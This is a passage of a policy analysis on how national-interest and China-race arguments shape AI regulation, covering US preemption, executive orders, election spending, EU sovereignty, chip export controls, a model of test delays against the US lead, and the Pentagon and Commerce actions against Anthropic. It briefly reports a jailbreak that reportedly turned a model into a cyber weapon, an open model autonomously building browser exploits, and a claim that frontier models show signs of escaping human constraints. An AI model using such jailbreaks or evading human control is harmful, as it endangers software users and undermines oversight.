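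In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, under which states could not regulate AI development. States would keep general laws on fraud and child protection, and control over where companies put data centres. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes the next step, a 269-page draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan in June that would have imposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build AI. By July they had narrowed the freeze to the three subjects that the FRONTIER Act covers.

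The proposal has since become more favorable to the states. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Trahan's November summary calls for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws stronger than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the rewritten bill by the end of November. As of December 2, there was still no comprehensive federal law on AI.

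Industry can argue for preemption without invoking China. At a panel in December, Matt Schruers, who heads the CCIA, pointed to state laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the data they need to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Legislators can check that conflict by reading the laws, and fix it without overriding every state safety rule. The CCIA's 2021 warnings about national security were much harder to test.

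### The executive order that Trump postponed

On May 21, 2026, Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity in front of technology executives. It would have set up a voluntary system for companies to give security agencies access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. The White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead".

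Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, had all spoken to Trump since the previous evening. Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that the testing could delay. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), Sacks reportedly argued that voluntary review could become a licensing system, slow American developers and give China the lead. The draft order already stated that it authorised no mandatory licensing.

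The industry was divided. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for the voluntary system.

This is the best evidence in the record that a national-interest appeal changed a decision. The White House had a settled plan, Trump dropped it within hours of the calls, and he cited the argument about China as his reason. But a source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation", so the appeal may have given him a respectable reason to do what he already wanted. Some in the industry also questioned why the Treasury Department would have a leading role.

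The effect was also smaller than the early headlines suggested. On June 2, twelve days later, Trump signed a nearly identical order. The main change identified in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) was a cut in the early-access period from 90 days to 30. The order, *PROMOTING ADVANCED ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE INNOVATION AND SECURITY* (White House, 2026), keeps participation voluntary and retains the statement about licensing.

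Companies therefore won a shorter review but did not stop the programme. The cut would also reduce the number of models the government had to review at once. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, had pointed out that developers once released six models in three months. At that rate, the government would be reviewing about six models at any time with 90-day reviews, and about two with 30-day reviews. But testers with a third of the time may miss dangers that take longer to find.

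The preference for voluntary arrangements continued. When the White House announced its accord with AI companies in September, the vice president praised working with them instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

### Political spending and the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on the November midterms through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation and said it would oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", while Public First wants stricter oversight. The table combines figures from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After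 $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half the money |
| Raised before the final campaign | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

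The success rates, 85% and 59%, are not a fair comparison because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. The two groups' direct contest in New York is more informative. In a Democratic primary in June, Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the sponsor of the state's RAISE Act. Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Money may still have hurt his campaign.

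Public First's donors deserve the same scrutiny as its rival's. Anthropic, which gave the group about $40 million, has a commercial stake in the rules that the group's candidates would write. The contribution shows that Anthropic wanted influence over those rules, but it doesn't show which clauses the company would support.

Democrats won both houses of Congress, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). More than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The new members include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, both of whom Public First had backed.

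Neither super PAC deserves credit for the overall result. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that both groups largely stopped directly supporting candidates in general elections, and that Democrats benefited from a strong national swing. Several winners campaigned on local anger about data centres. Still, spending by people who promoted the race with China did not stop voters from electing candidates who favoured regulation.

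### Europe's appeals to sovereignty

In European appeals to national interest, the rival is often the United States. In November 2023, during the last weeks of negotiations over the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. They proposed codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties. France wanted to protect Mistral and Germany Aleph Alpha, two young companies that hoped to catch up with American developers. Mistral also had help from Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company and owned shares in it.

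The three governments did not get what they asked for, because the final law places binding documentation duties on developers of general-purpose models. It also requires testing and incident reporting for the most capable models, which it presumes to include any trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. It partly exempts open-source models below that level, and Mistral's models at the time were well below it. Large member states can block a law together, so the three governments' objections probably affected the compromise. But Google had also asked for codes of conduct, so it is hard to separate the effect of concern for European companies from that of wider industry lobbying.

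In February 2024, two months after the deal on the EU AI Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a small investment. Mistral remained a French company, but the partnership was awkward for politicians who had defended it as an alternative to American technology. Governments that protect a domestic developer could ask for commitments about ownership and partnerships in return.

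Later appeals to "technological sovereignty" have mostly brought investment. The AI Now Institute describes a €20 billion EU initiative for "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 AI chips, and some €110 billion in investment pledges that French President Macron announced in February 2025. Much of the pledged money came from investors in the United Arab Emirates and Canada. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, promotes "sovereign AI" to governments around the world and sells them the hardware to build it.

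A July 2026 paper from the Austrian institute oiip argues that most states can get AI that is good enough for their strategic needs without developing their own frontier models, because open-source models have usually caught up within months. That depends on foreign developers continuing to release open models, so sovereignty is a reasonable concern. But a government could also address that concern by securing its own computing power and adapting open models, neither of which would require lighter safety rules for a national champion.

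### Opposite requests in chip policy

Anthropic and Nvidia both say that their preferred chip policy would help the United States beat China, but they want opposite policies.

| | Anthropic | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | China could "surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first | America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world" |
| Request | Tighter controls on chip exports | Looser controls |
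| Commercial stake | Fewer chips for Chinese competitors | More sales to Chinese customers |

They disagree about what China would do without American chips. Anthropic's position assumes that Chinese developers would fall behind. Supporters of Nvidia's position, including Sacks, argue that a ban would push China to build its own chips faster, and that it is better for Chinese AI to depend on American hardware. Both sides appeal to the national interest, so such appeals can't settle the disagreement. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* calls it a legitimate debate.

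Chip export policy has moved in both directions, and neither change is good evidence that national-interest arguments swayed it. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Perry World House points out that the government would get a share of the proceeds. That could explain the decision, as could Huang's close relationship with Trump. By May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues, but none had shipped. Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

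In November 2026, the government adopted a position closer to Anthropic's by barring Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Congress also began considering stricter controls for the annual defence bill. The timing of these moves does not establish that Anthropic's lobbying caused them.

Legislators could ask both companies for predictions and check them later. Nvidia could estimate how many fewer chips Chinese manufacturers would produce over the next two years if Nvidia were allowed to sell in China, and Anthropic could estimate how much further behind Chinese models would fall under the controls it wants.

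## Testing the argument that regulation would hand the lead to China

Some of the people who most want to keep a lead over China also take the dangers of AI seriously. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed an "entente" strategy, which he credited to a draft from RAND. As Transformer describes the strategy, allied countries would scale AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to key chips. Authoritarian countries could then become liberal democracies and share in AI's economic benefits, or face a military with better AI.

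Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more urgent case that year in *Situational Awareness*. He called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy capacity and warned that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He also argued that a comfortable lead would make AI safer, because the leader could use some of it to solve safety problems. Soon afterwards he launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, so he has a financial stake in the expansion he recommended.

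The argument is strongest if AI systems will soon do most of the work of improving AI. A developer three months ahead might then extend its lead each week, and even a short lead at the right moment could determine which country has military superiority for a long time.

Even so, believing that the lead matters is not a reason to reject every rule. Amodei wants the United States to keep its lead and also supports binding safety laws. Someone who says that a particular rule would hand the lead to China has to show that China is trying to reach the same goal, that the rule would slow American companies enough to change who leads, that losing the lead would do more harm than the rule prevents, and that no other measure would protect the lead.

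In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri rejects this reasoning. He argues that leads in AI don't last, that well-designed rules need not slow innovation, and that racing without safeguards makes a country less secure. He is right about some of this, but parts of his evidence are weak.

### What China is aiming for

China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. According to Transformer, the plan concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", without committing to any particular approach.

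Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. A state-led AGI project would probably require pooling the country's computing power, which the government has not done. Kyle Chan of Brookings says that Chinese developers are racing in other ways, by working on efficiency, adoption and building AI into physical products. He attributes this partly to government policy and partly to the constraints they face.

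Some Chinese companies have more ambitious goals than those in their government's plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) have all said they want to build AGI, but they have had much less money than US companies. Z.ai raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. That could change quickly. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, noted that Z.ai's market value had grown about tenfold since its January listing, to $65 billion in July.

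Published plans also cannot rule out a secret programme, and Chinese leaders do talk about competition. In 2018 Xi Jinping told officials to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. The evidence suggests that China wants to lead in AI, but not that its government is running a crash programme to build AGI first. This weakens Aschenbrenner's argument more than Amodei's, because a Chinese company could build a model with great military value without such a programme.

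### What a rule would actually hold up

Abiri gives a good example of companies blaming regulation for too much. He cites research by Anu Bradford, who traces Europe's technology gap mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. Digital regulation adds real costs, especially for small firms, but she thinks it explains much less of the gap.

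Most of his other evidence comes from outside AI and only weakly supports his claim. British financial firms in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial of new products, got authorisation 40% faster than usual. That compares two forms of regulation, so it cannot show that regulated firms move faster than unregulated ones. His example of American drug approvals, where the median review fell from 26.6 months to 9.9, has the same problem. A 9.9-month review would also last as long as most or all of the American lead in AI. He also cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors called regulatory clarity the main catalyst for growth, but the survey was about digital assets.

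Abiri admits that bad rules can be expensive, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, which added more than $50 billion a year to American banks' costs. His more modest conclusion, that the design of a rule matters more than whether there is one, is easier to defend.

One way to tell whether a rule would slow a company is to ask which work it would hold up. A company can write a safety framework or report an incident while its chips keep running. A mandatory test delays a release if the company must wait for the result before releasing the model, and it delays later models only if the company must also wait before training them.

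### Why estimates of the lead differ

Estimates of the American lead range from about three months to two years, depending on what the researchers measured.

At the short end, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind publicly available closed models on December 3. He counted the days since one of those closed models had first reached Kimi's score on an index that combines many tests. In October, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a similar method on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index and found a gap twice as long for another Chinese model, GLM-5.3.

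Timing explains some of the difference. A gap measured this way grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot, its developer, released the weights on November 4. People can therefore make China look closer by quoting the figure from the day of a release, or further behind by waiting a month.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. When Moonshot released the earlier Kimi K3 in July, it scored close to the best American models on popular benchmarks, but The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reported that it was far behind in cybersecurity and mathematics. One possible reason is distillation from American models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests that anyone can download and eight to ten months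 on private ones. Developers can fit their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably closer to how the models perform in practice.

Even within cybersecurity, the gap depends on the task. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* explains that the shorter figure came from 70 separate tasks, and the longer one from simulated attacks on whole networks, including one with 32 steps. The simulations require a model to keep to a plan for much longer, but AISI had fewer of them and treats them as weaker evidence.

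None of these figures exactly measures the gap between the United States and China. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure. The comparisons also leave out models that companies use only internally.

The gap in computing power is much larger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit of comparison. Epoch AI measured the site's cooling equipment in satellite images, estimated how much electricity it could support, and used that to estimate the number of chips. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* puts Horinger at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger reached its estimated size in August 2026. Epoch AI lists a Google site of about 80,000 H100-equivalents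 as the world's largest in August 2024, so on this measure Horinger was two years behind.

But a single site is a poor guide to a country's total computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips it rents abroad, though the true number could be very different. Horinger would be about 3% of that total. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about seven to one rather than fourteen to one.

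Computing power is also an input, and developers can partly make up for having less of it. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, yet its models are only about 6.5 months ahead, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Heffernan (2026), in the investor's commentary *United States vs China*, adds that the think tank calculates the lead would be about 13 months without distillation, which would mean that copying from American models closes half the gap.

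A legislator should therefore use the measure that fits the rule. For a rule about testing models for hacking ability, that measure is the cybersecurity gap, and a company that cites the three-month figure to oppose the rule is using the wrong number.

### Whether leads last

Abiri argues that no lead in AI is durable. He points out that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese model in Chatbot Arena shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025.

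That shows how quickly competitors catch up with a particular model, but a country can keep its lead by releasing better models. In Raschka's data, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind this summer, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. The gap got shorter, but American companies were still ahead at each release.

Abiri says that if competitors catch up within months anyway, giving up safety rules brings very little lasting advantage. But a 30-day delay also uses up a larger share of a 90-day lead than of a two-year one.

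### A 30-day test against a 90-day lead

Suppose an American company and a Chinese company each take 180 days to train a new model, and the Chinese company matches each American model 90 days after it comes out. Congress then requires a 30-day safety test before release, the same length as the early access that companies can voluntarily give the government under June's executive order.

In the first case, the American company trains its next model while testers examine the finished one. Each release comes 30 days later than it otherwise would, so the lead in released models falls from 90 days to 60. It then stays at 60 because testing doesn't interrupt training. If testers can start on a nearly finished version during training, the release may not be delayed.

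In the second case, the company cannot start training its next model until the test of the current one is over. Each model takes 210 days instead of 180, so the company loses another 30 days with each one. It releases its third model on day 630 (3 × 210), which is also when the Chinese company matches it (3 × 180 + 90), and the Chinese company is ahead by the fourth model.

In the third case, the Chinese company has to go through the same test and wait. Both companies now take 210 days per model, so the lead stays at 90 days.

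| American lead at release | Test runs alongside training | Test delays each successor | China does the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 60 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Second model | 60 days | 30 days | 90 days |
| Third model | 60 days | 0 days | 90 days |
| Fourth model | 60 days | China leads by 30 days | 90 days |

Whether a test delays the next model matters more than how long the test takes. With a 90-day lead, a 60-day test that ran while the next model trained would leave a 30-day lead indefinitely, while a 10-day test that delayed every successor would use up the lead after nine models. The starting lead also matters. With a lead of six and a half months, as in cybersecurity, China would not get ahead in the second case until the seventh model, about four years later.

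Most proposals for testing before release resemble the first case, because they don't stop a company from training. The example may overstate how much they would shrink the American lead. A developer that distills American models has to wait for their release, so delaying it would slow that developer too.

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model for AI research is closer to the second case. If the model would have doubled the speed of research, a 60-day wait sets the company back 30 days, and a 90-day wait sets it back 45. The company would lose that time again with every such model. The worry about China is therefore much more serious for this rule than for a release test, and it matters much more whether China would adopt a similar rule.

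### Whether China would match a rule

In January 2025, David Sacks complained that President Biden had restricted American companies with his executive order on AI without asking whether China would do the same, and added "Obviously not." But China had required security assessments for public generative AI services since August 2023. Abiri notes that the assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by about six months. Most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks, once companies knew what documents to provide.

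These rules largely control what a chatbot says, and require it to uphold "core socialist values", so they are not equivalent to a test for catastrophic risk. The government also dropped a plan to license every service in advance, which Reuters took as a sign that it wanted to support the industry. The ERNIE Bot case shows that China is willing to delay its own companies, but it also complicates Abiri's argument by showing that a mandatory review can take much longer than 30 days.

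China may be moving towards broader rules. On November 3, 2026, its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. That month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

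The essay suggests that people close to the Party leadership take these risks seriously, or at least that the Party is willing to let them say so. It does not commit any Chinese company to a test or a delay, and the promised standards could be strict or could again mostly concern content. Nobody can count on a matching Chinese rule yet, but the claim that "China would never agree" is weaker than it was a year ago.

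American rhetoric can make an agreement less likely. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its 2025 Action Plan, which opens by describing a race for global dominance. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant there said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's account, but it describes a plausible way that predicting China won't cooperate could help make the prediction come true.

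Legislators can write rules that don't depend on predicting what China will do. They could require release tests now, but limit AI research only if China adopts a comparable limit that inspectors can verify. They could also require a review of either rule if the US lead on a named measure fell below, say, 45 days.

### Whether losing the lead would be worse

A rule can be worthwhile even if it shrinks the American lead over China. Suppose a rule makes a catastrophe caused by an American model one percentage point less likely, but makes China two percentage points more likely to take the lead. The rule is worthwhile if the catastrophe would be more than twice as bad as losing the lead. Nobody knows the real numbers, but supporters and opponents of a rule often discuss only the risk that helps their own case.

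Abiri falls into the second group. He argues that deregulation would make cyberattacks and misinformation easier in the near term, spread the ability to make biological weapons in the medium term, and eventually lead countries to deploy AGI they cannot control. These dangers are a good reason to want effective rules, but their size is not evidence that a particular rule would reduce them, just as the size of the Chinese threat is not evidence that a particular rule would make it worse.

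American rules also don't bind Chinese developers. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, with no human input. It worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but users had not yet received. Anyone can download this model, so an American release rule can only delay criminals' access to such abilities by roughly the length of the gap, as Anthropic's restriction of Mythos did.

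How much a lost lead matters depends largely on how fast AI is improving. If competitors keep catching up quickly, a Chinese lead would probably be short, and the United States could recover. If AI is about to start improving itself rapidly, the first country to reach that point might stay ahead. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi guessed that the model was about six months behind the frontier. He noted that this was fewer months than before, but that "the months are denser now".

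But rapid self-improvement would also make a mistake at the frontier more dangerous, because developers would have less time to notice a problem and the model could do more damage. Someone who thinks a few months could decide the future therefore has more reason both to worry about China and to want models tested. Aschenbrenner's argument also supports testing, since he values a lead partly because the leader can use some of it to work on safety. A country that refused to use even 30 days for this would give up that benefit.

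### Other ways to protect the lead

Chip controls could protect more of the lead than a release test would lose. Epoch AI found that Huawei is short of the advanced memory that AI chips need. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as it got from within China in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. China therefore depends heavily on foreign technology, and the Institute for Progress expects American-designed chips to provide about 65% of the country's AI computing power in 2027. The Council on Foreign Relations, in an article that favours keeping the controls, estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

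Developers can also make their models harder to copy. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that restrictions on renting chips abroad and better defences against distillation could widen the US lead, now three to six months, to about nine. Zhipu has reportedly already postponed releases because it has fewer chips. If the nine-month forecast is right, the United States would gain three to six months, while a 30-day test alongside training would cause a one-time delay of one month.

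Like Nvidia's supporters, Abiri worries that chip controls will backfire. He adds that the controls push Chinese developers to use their chips more efficiently. DeepSeek is already adapting its software to Huawei's chips. He may be right about the long run, but the controls would still give the United States some time, which opponents of a release test say it cannot spare.

Some safety rules would help protect the lead. A thief who copied an American company's model weights could wipe out the company's advantage over China in a day. A law requiring strong security for those weights might slow the company's researchers a little, but anyone worried about China has a good reason to support it.

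Opponents of a rule can reply that the United States should control chips, guard its models and also avoid the rule, since every extra day helps. This position is consistent, but it is a much smaller claim than saying the rule would hand China the lead. To defend it, opponents would have to explain why those extra days are worth more than what the test might find.

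## When governments invoke the national interest against AI companies

A company that calls AI vital to national security gives the government a reason to take control of it. In 2026 the US government used national-security powers against Anthropic twice. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of Claude, and in June the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off foreign users from its two newest models. National-interest appeals therefore don't reliably free AI companies from government control, but the public doesn't necessarily learn anything about safety when the government uses these powers.

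### The contract dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human making the decision.

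In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining limits but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the former, and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI could do. The Pentagon objected to giving a supplier any veto over lawful operations. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, said Anthropic had suggested that the military call the company in real time if it needed an exception, which commanders would not want to do during an operation.

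On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats treated Claude as both dangerous and indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* notes that the Pentagon had no authority to extend a ban beyond defence contracts.

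Anthropic refused even though it knew what Hegseth had threatened, and it later told the California court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A company that didn't care about the two limits would probably have signed, so the refusal suggests that Anthropic did care about them. But it is weak evidence about Anthropic's other promises, since the company dropped its commitment to pause in the same month.

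### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon relied on two procurement laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
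| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful (August 27) | Designation lawful, by 2-1 (September 25) |
| Retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |

In California, the government's whole rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, which warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. Two days after the date on the memo, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" on a contract. The government later backed away from most of its rationale, because undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of what the memo called the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech.

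The appeals court was interpreting a broader law than the California court. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive, and that Anthropic did so by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. The Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying they had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions". They also had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower law.

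Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions it disliked. National Law Review adds that even a software supplier that can cut off customers for not paying might qualify. The objection is serious because a definition that covers ordinary software companies does little to identify dangerous ones.

The courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive, and the evidence partly supports both views. Hegseth made his threat before Amodei's public refusal and tied it to the contract, which fits the appeals court's view of a contractual dispute with a company whose advocacy the Pentagon had tolerated for years. But the press had been covering the dispute for weeks by then, and Michael's memo listed Anthropic's public statements among the reasons the company had become a greater risk. If the Pentagon had only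 wanted different terms, it could have changed suppliers, and Amodei had offered to help with the switch.

For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but the appeals ruling does not ban Claude across the government. On October 13, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* quotes the company's complaint that the ruling turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor".

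The government opposed the rehearing request on November 18, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. As of early December, the court had not announced a decision.

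### The June order on Mythos and Fable

On June 12, three days after releasing Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter directed it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

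The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the letter's two legal grounds. One was a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule about exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

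Neither fit well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable's users send prompts and get answers but never receive the model itself. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. A rule about military intelligence in particular countries was also an odd reason to lock out every foreigner. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority.

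Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that export law offered a plausible basis, most clearly for controlling a model's weights. But he noted that export controls had not traditionally covered remote access, which was why the House had passed a bill in January to extend them.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak that could make Fable work as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and the software flaws it revealed were minor.

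Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws. Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit one of them, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. This is the company's own account, but it names the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. If Anthropic is right, barring foreigners from Fable did very little to keep this ability from them.

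The government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Between those dates, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). The word "approve" is striking because the administration's executive order, signed that month, said that it authorised no mandatory licensing.

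### Whether Anthropic's warnings backfired

Some technologists blamed Anthropic for the order, saying its constant warnings had alarmed the government. The Financial Times tested part of this claim by analysing official statements, social media posts and articles by Anthropic, OpenAI and their chief executives. In 2026, about 5 in every 1,000 of Anthropic's words concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 of OpenAI's.

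The count shows that Anthropic talked about these subjects much more, but not that officials acted because of it. A company in a public fight over restrictions on military use would score highly on such a measure even if it said nothing about catastrophic risk.

The critics have some better evidence. Amodei published his June essay on blocking dangerous models two days before the order. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the essay treated Mythos as the "emblematic example" of the threat frontier models pose to national security. Officials who had read the essay would have had more reason to worry about a report that someone could get past Fable's safeguards.

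But Amazon's report explains the timing better. OpenAI warned roughly an eighth as often, yet the White House asked it that same month to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners because of the model's abilities. OpenAI agreed, so its case doesn't show whether the government would have ordered a less outspoken company to comply. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who said the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. The feud with the Pentagon may also have made officials less patient with Anthropic, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The warnings probably contributed, but the model's hacking ability and Anthropic's reported refusal are more likely to be the main causes.

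Opponents have since used Anthropic's warnings against it. Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, reports that a Trump-allied group cited the company's statements about the dangers of frontier models when it urged the appeals court not to rehear the supply-chain case.

### Control without public evidence

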